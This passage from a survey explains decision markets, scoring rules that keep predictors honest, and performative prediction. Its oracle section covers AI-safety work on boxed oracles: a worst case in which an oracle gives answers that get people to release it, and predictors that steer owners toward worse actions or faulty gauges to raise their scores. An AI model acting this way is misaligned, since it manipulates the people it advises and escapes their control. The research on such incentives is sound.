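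This works because the probabilities cancel. Let *d*ₐ be the probability that the owner chooses action *a*, and let *S*ₐ be the expected score of the forecast for *a* if she takes it. The predictor receives *S*ₐ/*d*ₐ with probability *d*ₐ, so action *a* contributes *d*ₐ × *S*ₐ/*d*ₐ = *S*ₐ to its expected score. The predictor can still influence which action the owner favours, but it gains nothing by doing so. Its total expected score is the sum of *S*ₐ over all the actions, as if she could take every action and score every forecast, and each term is highest when the forecast for that action is honest.

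The table shows this for the owner's original decision, in which an overhaul would succeed with probability 0.75 and a patch with probability 0.05. She uses the quadratic rule and takes the action that looks better 99 times in 100.

| Report for overhaul and patch | Expected score, undivided | Expected score, divided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.05 (honest) | 0.628 | 1.530 |
| 0.01 and 0.05 (steering) | 0.891 | 0.435 |

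After the false report, the owner overhauls the machine only one time in a hundred, but when she does, she multiplies the predictor's bad score by 100.

In a market, the organizer divides each trader's net score in the same way, which also stops traders from profiting by getting a mispriced action chosen. In the solar and wind example, the expert now expects to gain 2/9 by correcting solar's price, whichever investment the company favours. If she also claims that wind has no chance, she expects to lose 0.32 on that lie, for a net loss of about 0.10.

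The first column of the table shows that a small random chance isn't enough without the division. With these two actions, the predictor gains from steering until the owner takes the worse-looking one about 21 percent of the time. No fixed percentage below 50 is safe for every pair, because the predictor needs only a tiny lie to reverse the order of two similar actions. If the probabilities of success are 0.30 and 0.28, the predictor still gains from steering when the owner takes the worse-looking action 40 percent of the time.

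A randomized scheme that gives a single predictor a strict incentive to be honest can still fail in a market. In an example by Chen and Kash, such a scheme chooses each action with probability proportional to its reported chance of success. If the market already shows the correct chances, 0.8 and 0.7, the next trader should leave them alone, but she does better by changing both to 0.75. The organizer subtracts the old forecast's score from hers, and her change lowers that score's expected value by reducing the overall chance of success from 0.753 to 0.750. The new prices no longer show the principal which action is better, and later traders with the same beliefs have no reason to change them. Dividing scores by the probability of the chosen action prevents this, because the old forecast's expected score then no longer depends on what she reports.

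The remedy assumes that traders care only about their average payment and the trade they are making now. Chen and colleagues note that someone who trades several times may still post a false price early on to mislead others, then profit by correcting the resulting errors. Ordinary prediction markets have the same weakness.

### Why every action needs a chance

Chen and colleagues also proved that, for honesty about every action to be the only best report, a market must choose at random, with a decision rule that gives every action a positive probability whatever the final forecast. Conversely, any decision rule that does this works with the divided score.

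The proof extends the argument about the two versions of the factory. If there is some final forecast after which the owner has no chance of choosing the patch, two traders who disagree only about the patch do best by making the same reports, even though their honest reports would differ.

The theorem allows a small exception for a single predictor. A scheme can give the predictor a strict incentive to be honest and still rule out an action after certain forecasts. Those forecasts must be so rare that an arbitrarily small change to any of them can produce a forecast after which every action has some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues doubt that this exception would be useful in practice.

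They compare the principal to an overworked teaching assistant who can mark only one question per exam. If students know which question he will mark, they will neglect the others. If he might mark any question, and gives more weight to those he was less likely to pick, a student's expected grade is the same as if he had marked them all. He doesn't have to announce the probabilities in advance. Likewise, the principal can choose her probabilities after seeing the forecasts, as long as the predictor trusts her to give every action some chance.

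### Contracts that pay more for unlikely actions

Traders are more used to buying contracts than to editing probabilities. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, showed how to get the same incentives with contracts. When the owner chooses an action with probability *r*, a contract on its success pays 1/*r* dollars if she takes it and it succeeds, and nothing otherwise. Unlike in Hanson's design, traders get no refund if she does something else.

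In Hanson's market, a trader who pays *x* for a contract on an action expects a profit of *r*(*q* − *x*), where *r* is the probability that the owner chooses the action and *q* is the probability that it succeeds if chosen. If she paid less than *q*, she gains by making the owner more likely to choose it. In Wang and Pfeiffer's market, her expected profit is *r* × *q* × (1/*r*) − *x*, or *q* − *x*, which doesn't depend on *r*. For example, if the owner has a 1 percent chance of choosing the patch, a contract on it pays $100 if the owner chooses it and it holds. If the patch has a 5 percent chance of holding, the contract is worth 5 cents, so the price still matches the probability of success.

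Buyers can't lose more than they have paid, so the organizer doesn't have to collect debts. But the organizer takes on the risk of large losses, because traders may buy any number of contracts on an unlikely action. If the owner draws that action and it succeeds, each contract pays a large multiple of a dollar, and no fixed reserve is certain to cover the total. This risk can't be eliminated, but Wang and Pfeiffer show that the organizer can shift it back to traders by having them sell contracts instead of buying them, or pass it on to outside insurers.

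### What random choice costs

Choosing at random occasionally does little harm when the alternatives are worse but not disastrous. If the owner patches the machine 1 percent of the time, her chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.743, whereas a predictor that steers her would lower it to 0.05. Random choice is more dangerous when one of the options is terrible. Suppose she has ten options, one of which would burn down the factory, and she gives each of the nine that look worse a 1 percent chance. Over a hundred such decisions, she would have about a 63 percent chance of burning down a factory. She can drop that option from her list, but only if she already knows that it is terrible.

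The decision maker also has to carry out whichever option she draws. In their 2011 paper, Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who uses a market to decide which of two software developers to hire. They concede that hiring the slower one because of a random draw is "simply not credible behavior". If traders expect the manager to ignore an unwelcome draw, the slower developer's real chance of being hired is zero, and the theorem applies again. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes basing real decisions on such markets as a hard problem, and cites both the 2010 manipulation result and the need for random choice. As an alternative that requires no random choice, Chen and colleagues propose asking one expert for a recommendation instead of a full set of forecasts.

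In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes that organizations that adopt policies by market randomly reject about 5 percent of the changes they would otherwise have adopted. This is a less harmful kind of randomness, since failing to make a good change usually does less damage than making a bad one. He aims to correct a different error, which arises when decision makers act on information that the prices don't reflect. The proposal would not stop steering, because changes that look bad would still have no chance of adoption, and a trader could make a good change look bad without anyone testing the claim. Hudson shows that with several predictors, some random choice can be useful even when deeply unpalatable actions have no chance of being chosen.

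Making the bad actions rarer also makes the predictor's score more variable, because the multiplier grows as the probability shrinks. The owner multiplies the score by 100 for an action with a 1 percent chance, and by a million for one with a one-in-a-million chance. With the honest forecasts above, the predictor's divided score is 0.88 or −0.13 if the owner overhauls the machine. If the owner draws the patch, it is 99.5 after a breakdown and −80.5 after a success. The average is 1.53, but the standard deviation is almost 10. A risk-averse predictor might refuse such a contract, or shade the forecasts to make the payment less erratic.

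The principal may also run out of money. Chen and colleagues prove that the most she could owe has no upper limit if she lets the probability of any action get arbitrarily close to zero. For a principal with a fixed budget, they propose giving each action a minimum probability, equal to the largest undivided payment it could require divided by the budget. The remaining probability goes to the action that looks best. With ten actions, a largest undivided payment of $1,000 for each and a budget of $50,000, the favourite gets 82 percent and each of the others gets 2 percent. With a budget below $10,000, the minimum probabilities would add up to more than 100 percent, so no choice of probabilities could guarantee that she stays within budget.

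In machine training, the average is useful only if the rare cases occur during training. If the trainer gives an action a one-in-a-thousand chance and runs a thousand rounds, the action has a 37 percent chance of never being chosen. The forecasts for that action then have no effect on the system's scores, just as under the max rule. If the action is chosen, a single outcome produces an update a thousand times the usual size. A trainer can sample bad actions harmlessly in a simulation, but outside one, the trainer must carry out the action to sample it.

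In Wang and Pfeiffer's urn simulations, the principal avoided extreme weights by picking the worse-looking urn with a 10 percent probability. The agents quickly learned to report accurately, but the principal did worse than one who had the same information and always picked the better urn.

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) uses a related technique to reduce the noise. It trains language-model agents by estimating how much each action contributed to the result. Replaying the task to check every action would take too much computation, so the method predicts each action's contribution and replays only a random selection of actions. For each replayed action, it divides the prediction's error by the probability of selecting that action and adds this to the prediction. The estimates are correct on average even if the predictions are poor, and a minimum selection probability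 limits how much the division can magnify an error. Better predictions reduce the noise but can't remove the part that comes from the replayed outcomes.

### Scoring forecasts against a signal

These costs arise because the principal scores forecasts against an outcome, and she sees only the outcome of the action she takes. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) scores them against something other than that outcome, so that she can always take the action that looks best. Suppose the owner has a rough test for each repair, which is positive two thirds of the time if the repair would work and one third of the time if it wouldn't. She keeps the results secret and asks the traders to predict them. A trader who thinks a repair would work with probability *q* should give a positive result a probability of (1 + *q*)/3, from which the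 owner can work out *q*. She scores the traders on the test results, so their scores do not depend on which repair she chooses.

A weaker test gives traders a weaker incentive. An error of 0.3 about the repair becomes an error of 0.1 about this test, and under a quadratic rule the penalty is one ninth as large. The owner must also know how reliable her test is, and the traders must not find out the results. If she has no test, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest giving one adviser a share of her profit in return for his information, and scoring the traders on how well they predict that information. This works only if the adviser doesn't trade in the market or collude with the traders.

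## Paying the predictor for results, 2010 to 2020

Random choice and secret tests both make it safer to reward accuracy. Another way to prevent steering is to give the predictor a stake in the outcome the principal wants. The principal can then always take the action that looks best. Othman and Sandholm gave the first example in 2010.

### A score that rises with the chance of success

Under their rule, a predictor that reports *p* scores 1 − (1 − *p*)² after a success and −*p*² after a failure, which is twice what the rule in their market example gives. If the true probability of success is *q*, its expected score is

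*q*[1 − (1 − *p*)²] − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*pq* − *p*² = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)².

Misreporting therefore lowers the expected score by (*p* − *q*)². The expected score for an honest report is *q*², which increases over the whole range from *q* = 0 to *q* = 1, as Theorem 5 requires.

In the 2010 example, action A would succeed with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25, and the logarithmic rule rewarded the predictor for understating A's probability. The table shows the expected scores under the new rule.

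| Report for A (truth 0.5) | Report for B (truth 0.25) | Action taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | A | 0.2500 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | A | 0.2500 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | B | 0.0625 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | B | −0.0051 |

The predictor now loses at least three quarters of its expected score if it gets B chosen. It can still misreport B without losing any score as long as the principal takes A, so the rule is quasi-strictly proper with the max rule. The rule also protects the factory owner, because the predictor expects a score of 0.5625 if it is honest and at most 0.0025 if it steers her to the patch.

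The rule amounts to an ordinary quadratic penalty, (1 − *p*)² after a success and *p*² after a failure, plus a bonus of 1 for success. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so it doesn't distort the forecast for a given action, but it gives the predictor an incentive to favor the action most likely to succeed.

A smaller bonus would not be enough. With a bonus of *c*, the honest score is *q*² − (1 − *c*)*q*, which falls before it rises if *c* is less than 1. If *c* is 0.5, an action with a 5 percent chance of success has an honest score of −0.0225, and one with a 25 percent chance has −0.0625. The predictor would therefore steer the owner toward the worse action. No finite bonus is enough for the logarithmic rule, because its honest score falls infinitely steeply near zero, but a bonus of 5 limits the problem to decisions in which even the best action has less than about a 2 percent chance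 of success.

The asymmetric rule also makes better information useful to the owner. In the earlier choice between a standard part and a new one, a predictor that doesn't know whether the new part suits her machine recommends the new part and expects to score 0.25. If it could find out first, it would expect to score 0.50, and the owner's chance of success would rise from 0.50 to 0.59. Under the symmetric quadratic rule, she gained nothing from the predictor's extra knowledge.

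### Asking for a recommendation

Othman and Sandholm's predictor still has to give a forecast for every action, though only one affects its score. Chen and colleagues ask a single expert to recommend an action and forecast its outcome. The decision maker takes that action and pays the expert according to the forecast and the outcome. In the simplest version, she ignores the forecast and pays a percentage of her profit. If solar energy has a two-thirds chance of earning $1 million and wind has a two-fifths chance, an expert paid 1 percent expects $6,667 for recommending solar and $4,000 for recommending wind.

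Chen and colleagues prove that such a payment rule exists exactly when a convex function (with a technical condition on its slope) can represent the decision maker's preferences. The function assigns a number to each probability distribution over outcomes, and if she strictly prefers one distribution to another, the preferred one must get a higher number.

An expert's highest expected payment from an action is a convex function of the true probabilities, for the same reason that *G* is convex. Under any payment rule, the expert therefore ranks actions by a convex function, so its ranking can match the decision maker's only if a convex function can represent her ranking. If a convex function does represent it, the function's tangents give her a payment rule under which the expert ranks actions as she does.

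Anyone who maximizes expected value meets the condition, because expected value is linear in the probabilities and linear functions are convex. A risk-averse owner who maximizes the expected utility of money also meets it, but she must then pay the predictor a share of her utility instead of her profit.

The condition excludes people who prefer a lottery to each of its prizes. Suppose the owner must lay off one of two equally good workers and thinks drawing lots is fairer than choosing. A convex function can't be higher in the middle than at both ends, so an expert would expect to be paid at least as much for recommending that one of the workers be laid off as for recommending the draw.

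If the function is strictly convex, its tangents also strictly reward an honest forecast for the recommended action. With two outcomes, *q*² is such a function, and it gives Othman and Sandholm's rule. With three or more outcomes, expected value alone does not provide a strictly convex function, and Chen and colleagues left open whether a decision maker without one could still reward an honest forecast.

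### Shares in the principal's project

Oesterheld and Conitzer answered this question in 2020 for principals who maximize expected utility. In their model, the principal has a finite list of actions and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The predictor recommends an action and gives a probability distribution over its outcomes. The principal follows the recommendation, observes the outcome and pays the predictor by a formula called a *decision scoring rule*. The rule is proper if the predictor always maximizes its expected payment by recommending the best action and forecasting its outcome honestly.

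The simplest proper rule gives the predictor a fixed number of shares in the project, each paying, say, $1 per unit of the principal's utility. The predictor then has an incentive to get the principal to take the best action, but no incentive to tell her how good that action is. The principal can find this out by selling the predictor shares at a rising price.

Suppose a success is worth 1 to the factory owner and a failure 0, and each share pays those amounts. The predictor can buy fractions of a share, and once it has bought *x* shares, the price of the next is *x*/2. If it recommends the overhaul, it values a share at 0.75, so it buys 1.5 shares, the point at which the price reaches 0.75, for a total of 0.5625. If the machine runs, the predictor gains 1.5 − 0.5625 = 0.9375, and if it breaks, the predictor loses 0.5625. These are the scores that Othman and Sandholm's rule gives for a report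 of 0.75. Under that rule, reporting *p* is equivalent to buying 2*p* shares for *p*².

The price list is the same whichever action the predictor recommends, so the predictor gains by recommending the action that makes the shares most valuable. The number of shares it buys reveals that action's expected utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from edge cases, every proper decision scoring rule gives or sells shares in this way. The number of shares can't fall as the reported expected utility rises, and it can't be negative, because a predictor with a negative number of shares would earn more when the outcome was worse.

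The value of a share must also be proportional to the principal's utility. If she paid the exponential of her utility instead, the predictor would recommend gambles. A guaranteed utility of 2 would pay 7.4, while an even chance of 0 or 3 would pay 10.5 on average, although its expected utility is 1.5.

The same price list works for profits. If the predictor reports an expected profit *m*, which must not be negative, and the actual profit is *y*, it receives 2*my* − *m*². The ordinary squared-error penalty, −(*y* − *m*)², equals 2*my* − *m*² − *y*². Its extra term, −*y*², penalizes the predictor for recommending an action with variable profits. Without that term, the expected payment for an honest report is the square of the mean profit, whatever the variance. With profits counted in units of $100,000, the investment in the earlier comparison that averages $100,000 now earns the predictor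 1 on average, and the safer one that averages $60,000 earns it 0.36.

### Why only expected utility can be rewarded

The principal might want to pay for an accurate forecast of the outcome as well as for a good recommendation. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, the best action has *m* equally likely outcomes and a bad action has one certain outcome. An honest forecast earns a quadratic score of 1/*m* for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so with ten outcomes, the predictor's score is 0.9 lower if it recommends the best action. Suppose the principal pays the predictor this score plus the return on one share, and the best action is worth 0.5 more to her than the bad one. Recommending the best action then earns the predictor 0.5 more on the share but 0.9 less for accuracy, so it recommends the bad action. Giving it two shares would solve this case, but not one in which the actions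 differ in value by only 0.1.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's Theorem 3.1 shows that no formula avoids this problem. If two forecasts for the recommended action imply the same expected utility, a proper rule can't strictly reward the predictor for giving the true one. So the principal can't strictly reward an honest report of the variance or of a particular outcome's probability unless the expected utility already determines that value.

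To see why, suppose the machine can run at full speed (worth 1), run at half speed (worth 0.5) or break down (worth 0). A cautious repair is certain to leave it at half speed. A bold repair is equally likely to lead to full speed or a breakdown. Both repairs have an expected utility of 0.5.

Suppose the owner values two repairs equally, but an honest predictor earns 0.01 more by recommending the cautious one because its outcome is easier to forecast. If the bold repair's chance of full speed were very slightly higher, the owner would prefer it, but the predictor's expected payment would hardly change, so it would still recommend the cautious repair. The same happens with any smaller premium, such as 0.001, if the improvement is small enough. A proper rule must therefore pay the same, on average, for honest forecasts of any two actions with equal expected utility. This payment is denoted *V*.

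Now suppose the predictor recommends the cautious repair but gives half speed a probability of only 0.5, with 0.25 each for full speed and a breakdown. If this false forecast were true, it would earn *V*, because its expected utility is also 0.5. Because the forecast is an even mixture of the two repairs' distributions, *V* is also the average of what it would earn if the cautious distribution were true and what it would earn if the bold one were true. Neither amount can be more than *V*, because an honest forecast would earn *V* in either case, and under a proper rule a false forecast never earns more in expectation than an honest one. Both amounts must therefore equal *V*, so the predictor loses nothing by giving the false forecast.

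As an exception to the theorem, the owner can fine the predictor if an outcome occurs that it gave zero probability, since an honest predictor never pays this fine. Boeken and colleagues later proved that an owner who knows her actions differ by at least some minimum amount can also safely pay a small bonus for accuracy.

The owner can still safely score the predictor for accuracy on events that its recommendation can't affect. If she will inspect the machine before acting, Oesterheld and Conitzer let the predictor recommend an action for each possible inspection result. The owner can also pay the predictor for an accurate forecast of that result, using the ordinary quadratic rule.

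### What the principal gives up

When there are only two outcomes, the owner loses little, because she can work out the probability of success from the expected utility. With more outcomes, she may need other details, such as the probability of a complete breakdown if she is deciding whether to reserve a spare machine. The predictor may tell her, but she can't pay it to get the answer right. Getting the recommendation first and then paying the same predictor for an accurate forecast doesn't help either, because a predictor that expects the later payment has a reason to recommend something predictable.

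The principal could pay someone else for the forecast. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, one expert sometimes knows the best action, and a second knows the probabilities of the outcomes of every action. If the first expert makes a recommendation, the principal follows it and pays him in proportion to her utility. She can then pay the second expert for accuracy, because his forecast can't change the decision.

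But if several experts can influence the decision, the restrictions apply to each of them. None may profit from the project's failure, so traders can't sell its shares short, as pessimists do in ordinary markets. A general scheme also can't pay experts according to how much they change the principal's beliefs. Suppose everyone expects the overhaul to succeed with probability 0.75, but one expert discovers that it would wreck the machine and that a patch would hold with probability 0.75. His expected reward is no higher than if he had found nothing and agreed with the others, because the expected utility is 0.75 in both cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's reward in advance based on how much the principal would pay for access to his information.

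The size of the share matters when information is costly. If the predictor already knows the answer, even a tiny share makes the best recommendation the most profitable one. But if an investigation would cost the predictor $10,000 and raise the owner's expected profit by $50,000, it will investigate only for a share of at least 20 percent.

The owner may not know the expected profit from the information, *v*, or its cost to the predictor, *c*. Let α be the predictor's share of the profit, and suppose that the owner would expect no profit without the information. If α*v* is at least *c*, the predictor investigates and she keeps (1 − α)*v*. She would have kept *v* − *c* by ordering the investigation at cost, so she falls short by at most α*v*. If α*v* is less than *c*, the predictor doesn't investigate, and she falls short by less than (1 − α)*v*. The larger of these two limits is smallest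 when α is one half. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* that no other contract gives a better guarantee. With *n* predictors, each should get 1/(*n* + 1) of the profit.

Half the profit is a high price for advice, and an expert who shares the profit also shares any loss. An expert who learns that every option will probably lose money may want to withdraw, and one with limited liability can't be made to pay. These problems disappear if the principal can always decline to act without losing money.

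The share must also outweigh any other interest the predictor has in the decision, such as a commission from the company that would do the overhaul. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies a different problem, in which the expert already cares which decision the principal makes, like a weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall that the mayor would rent if she expected rain. Its compensation rules pay a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision, so the principal must know the expert's utility. But the mayor can check the forecast whatever she decides, because her decision doesn't affect the weather.

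Paying for results also requires the principal to measure how good the outcome was, so she has to state her preferences in advance, which a symmetric rule does not require. Hudson, who favours competition between predictors, counts this against the approach. If the owner leaves noise out of her utility function, the predictor has no reason to avoid a repair that makes the machine unbearably loud. With full forecasts, she could see the problem and choose another repair. A developer who could write down an accurate utility function could also train a system to pursue it directly, without asking for forecasts.

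Hudson adds that an outcome may change the principal's utility function or her ability to report it honestly. If she pays the predictor according to how satisfied she says she is, it gains from actions that make her easier to please or afraid to complain.

Suppose a repair has a 30 percent chance of success, but a contractor offers to do it with a faulty gauge that would record a success 60 percent of the time. A predictor scored for accuracy by the quadratic rule would prefer the correct gauge, because its readings are easier to predict (an expected score of 0.58 against 0.52). Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, the predictor would prefer the faulty gauge, which raises its expected score from 0.09 to 0.36. Accuracy scoring doesn't always protect against faulty gauges, since one that always showed success would be perfectly predictable. But a predictor with shares gains from anything that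 makes the recorded outcome look better, even if the repair fails.

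## AI oracles and predictions that change what they predict, 2012 to 2023

Some AI safety researchers hoped to make a very capable AI safe by limiting what it could do. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an *oracle AI*, which does nothing except answer questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

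One danger of AI oracles is that people act on their answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, modelled an oracle that gives whichever answer earns it the most reward. As a deliberate worst case, they assumed that at least one possible answer would get people to release the oracle, and that release would bring it the highest reward. But an answer can also cause problems without leading to the oracle's release.

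Suppose the factory owner asks only whether her machine will run through the winter, without mentioning repairs. She plans to patch it, but will order an overhaul if the forecast is below 0.5. As before, an overhaul would succeed with probability 0.75 and a patch with probability 0.05. No forecast can then be accurate. If the predictor reports a number below 0.5, she orders the overhaul, and the probability becomes 0.75. If it reports 0.5 or higher, she patches the machine, and the probability becomes 0.05.

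### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a *counterfactual oracle*. Each time someone asks it a question, a random device decides whether to hide the answer. If the answer is hidden, nobody ever reads it, and an automatic system scores it with a proper scoring rule once the outcome is known. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. The oracle is rewarded only for answers that can't affect the outcome through a reader, so it does best by reporting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

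For the owner, that forecast is 0.05, because she would patch the machine if she heard nothing. The forecast is useful because it leads her to order the overhaul, after which it is no longer true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about warnings in general, that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that help them prevent the predicted harm.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was public, a company earned 70 percent of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones. A public forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but training did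 not reward the oracle for finding it.

The design is less useful for choosing between actions. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment when the answer is hidden. Likewise, if the owner always patches the machine when she sees no forecast, she never tests the oracle's forecast for an overhaul. To get honest forecasts for both repairs, she has to choose a repair at random whenever the forecasts are hidden. She doesn't need to divide the scores by her probabilities of choosing each repair, a step that Chen and colleagues' scheme requires, because those probabilities don't depend on what the oracle reports. When she sees the forecasts, she can always take the action that looks best.

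Suppose the device hides one pair of forecasts in fifty, and the owner then tosses a coin. She ends up patching the machine in 1 percent of her decisions, which is as bad for her as choosing the patch 1 percent of the time under Chen and colleagues' scheme. But their scheme scores a forecast after every decision, while hers does so after only one in fifty, so the oracle learns nothing from the other 98 percent, including every case in which she acted on its advice.

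Using a coin toss to decide when the forecasts are hidden also matters. If the owner used her own judgement instead, she might overhaul only the machines that sounded bad to her. The best-scoring forecast for an overhaul would then describe those machines and would mislead her about the rest.

The design can also fail if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first is then scored on what happens after people have read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking the question again. Their alternative, a *low-bandwidth oracle*, may choose only from a short list of answers that its users consider safe. People read the answers it is scored on, so it can still make a forecast come true by announcing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend it for questions whose best answer stays the same once people have heard it.

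### Stable forecasts and high-scoring forecasts

The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces economists' concern about public forecasts to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast invalidates it by changing what people do. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. A continuous curve plotting the resulting probability against the forecast probability, both between 0 and 1, must somewhere meet the line where the two are equal.

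The owner's response jumps at a forecast of 0.5, so no forecast is correct for her. If instead the chance that she orders an overhaul fell steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecast rose, a forecast of 0.44 would be *self-consistent*, meaning still correct after it is announced. But it would leave her with a 44 percent chance of success, when ordering the overhaul would have given her 75 percent.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the subject into machine learning. A *performative prediction* changes the probability of the outcome it describes. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe how a forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, making the forecast come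 true, whereas predicting that a discharged patient will soon return to hospital can prompt follow-up care that prevents the return.

Perdomo and colleagues define two standards for such predictions. A model is *performatively stable* if it predicts best on the data that appear after its own release, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would score better when each is tested on the data that its own release produces.

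To see the difference, suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast *p* of the probability that the owner's company will survive the year. A lower forecast drives more customers away, so the actual probability of survival is 0.525 + 0.25*p*. The table uses the same quadratic scoring rule as before.

| Published forecast | Actual probability after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.55 |
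| **0.70 (self-consistent)** | **0.700** | **0.58** |
| 0.80 (highest score) | 0.725 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.58 |
| 1.00 | 0.775 | 0.55 |

A forecast of 0.70 is self-consistent, but a forecast of 0.80 scores best. Publishing 0.80 makes survival more likely and therefore easier to predict, which raises the expected score for an accurate forecast from 0.580 to 0.601. The published forecast is too high by 0.075, but this error lowers the score by only 0.011. If the newspaper had more influence, so that the actual probability was 0.42 + 0.4*p*, the self-consistent forecast would still be 0.70, but a forecast of certain survival would score best, even though the actual probability would then be 0.82.

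Perdomo and colleagues give a general formula for examples of this form. Let ε be the strength of the influence, and let μ be how far the actual probability would be from 0.5 if the forecast were 0.5. The stable forecast is μ/(1 − ε) away from 0.5, and the optimal forecast is μ/(1 − 2ε) away. In the first newspaper example, μ is 0.15 and ε is 0.25, so the distances are 0.2 and 0.3.

Ordinary retraining leads to the stable forecast. If the newspaper starts by publishing 0.90, it finds that 75 percent of such companies survive. It then publishes 0.75, finds that 71 percent survive, and soon settles at 0.70. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Without these conditions, the forecasts may never settle. For example, a predictor retrained each winter on the owner's results would keep alternating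 between 0.75 and 0.05.

The field still uses both definitions. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) stress that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other. They add that stability is much easier to check, because checking it requires data only from the model in use, while checking optimality requires a comparison with what every other model would have caused.

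### Why a self-consistent forecast rarely scores best

The newspaper's incentive to exaggerate is typical. When a forecast moves slightly away from the self-consistent one, the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the move, while the gain from a more predictable outcome grows in proportion to the move. A small enough exaggeration therefore raises the expected score, unless the expected score of an honest forecast is flat at that point, as it is at 0.5 under a symmetric rule.

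Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proved this for symmetric, strictly proper scoring rules and two kinds of influence. In one, the outcome moves toward the forecast, as in the newspaper example. In the other, confident forecasts make the outcome less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay home on election day because they expect an easy win.

The election case also shows that an "honest" forecast can mean either the probability if no forecast is published or the probability after publication. Suppose a candidate would win with probability 0.9 if nobody published a forecast. In Chan's model, publishing 0.9 lowers the candidate's chance to 0.64, while a published forecast of 0.78 would be correct. Chan counts 0.9 as the honest answer, and a counterfactual oracle would also report 0.9. Someone betting on the election after reading the forecast would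 prefer 0.78.

As a remedy, Chan proposes paying experts a fixed salary and fining them when an audit finds that they misreported. The audit has to determine how far a forecast was from the true probability, which is hard when a false forecast looks as plausible as the true one. Chan also finds it unclear how anyone could fine an AI system.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, count a forecast as honest if it is self-consistent, and they let forecasts influence outcomes in any way. They assume that the predictor knows how the outcome responds to its forecast but the principal does not. They show that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the only self-consistent forecast does not score best. If the response is smooth and drawn at random from a broad family, the best-scoring forecast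 is almost never self-consistent, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

Some situations have several self-consistent forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI's prediction of whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read it. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each match the probability of a run after publication. Under the quadratic rule, 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected score, 0.82, although 0.9 is far worse for the bank. The best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. Publishing it makes the actual probability about 0.95 and gives an expected score of 0.89, while no forecast near 0.1 scores more than about 0.84.

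With two outcomes, the principal can reduce the error by choosing a different scoring rule. When the best-scoring forecast is not 0 or 1, its error equals the strength of the influence times *G*′/*G*″, where *G*′ is the slope of the honest score and *G*″ is the slope's rate of change. For the quadratic rule, this ratio is the forecast's distance from 0.5, so the error in the newspaper example is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. To keep the error small everywhere, the slope must change quickly relative to its size, so Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule whose slope grows exponentially. If the principal knows a limit on the influence, she can use such a rule to make the error as small as she likes.

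But the penalty for misreporting then varies enormously with the probability being predicted. If the influence is 0.25 and the error must stay below 0.01, a small misreport lowers the predictor's score about 65 times as much near two thirds as near one half, and almost 500 million times as much near 0.9 as near 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the penalties vary exponentially under every rule with this kind of guarantee. They expect that an AI trained on such a rule might predict poorly wherever the penalties are small. The rule also makes the predictor favour one of the two outcomes, because its score for an honest prediction rises with that outcome's probability over the whole range from 0 to 1. In the bank example, the principal would want to set up the rule so that it favours no run.

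Even this remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a given limit on how strongly predictions influence outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response within that limit. When the influence is weak, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee is at least proportional to the strength of the influence.

They also calculated the size of the errors under the quadratic scoring rule. With two outcomes and a linear response, the largest error is half the strength of the influence, for strengths up to 0.5. At 0.5, a predictor may do best by reporting certainty when the actual probability is about 0.75. For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear responses and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them. The average Euclidean distance between forecast and truth was 0.100, an error that could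 come from moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The best-scoring forecasts were on average 0.152 away from the self-consistent ones. Real readers don't respond to forecasts in random linear ways, so these figures show only that large errors are common in a simple model.

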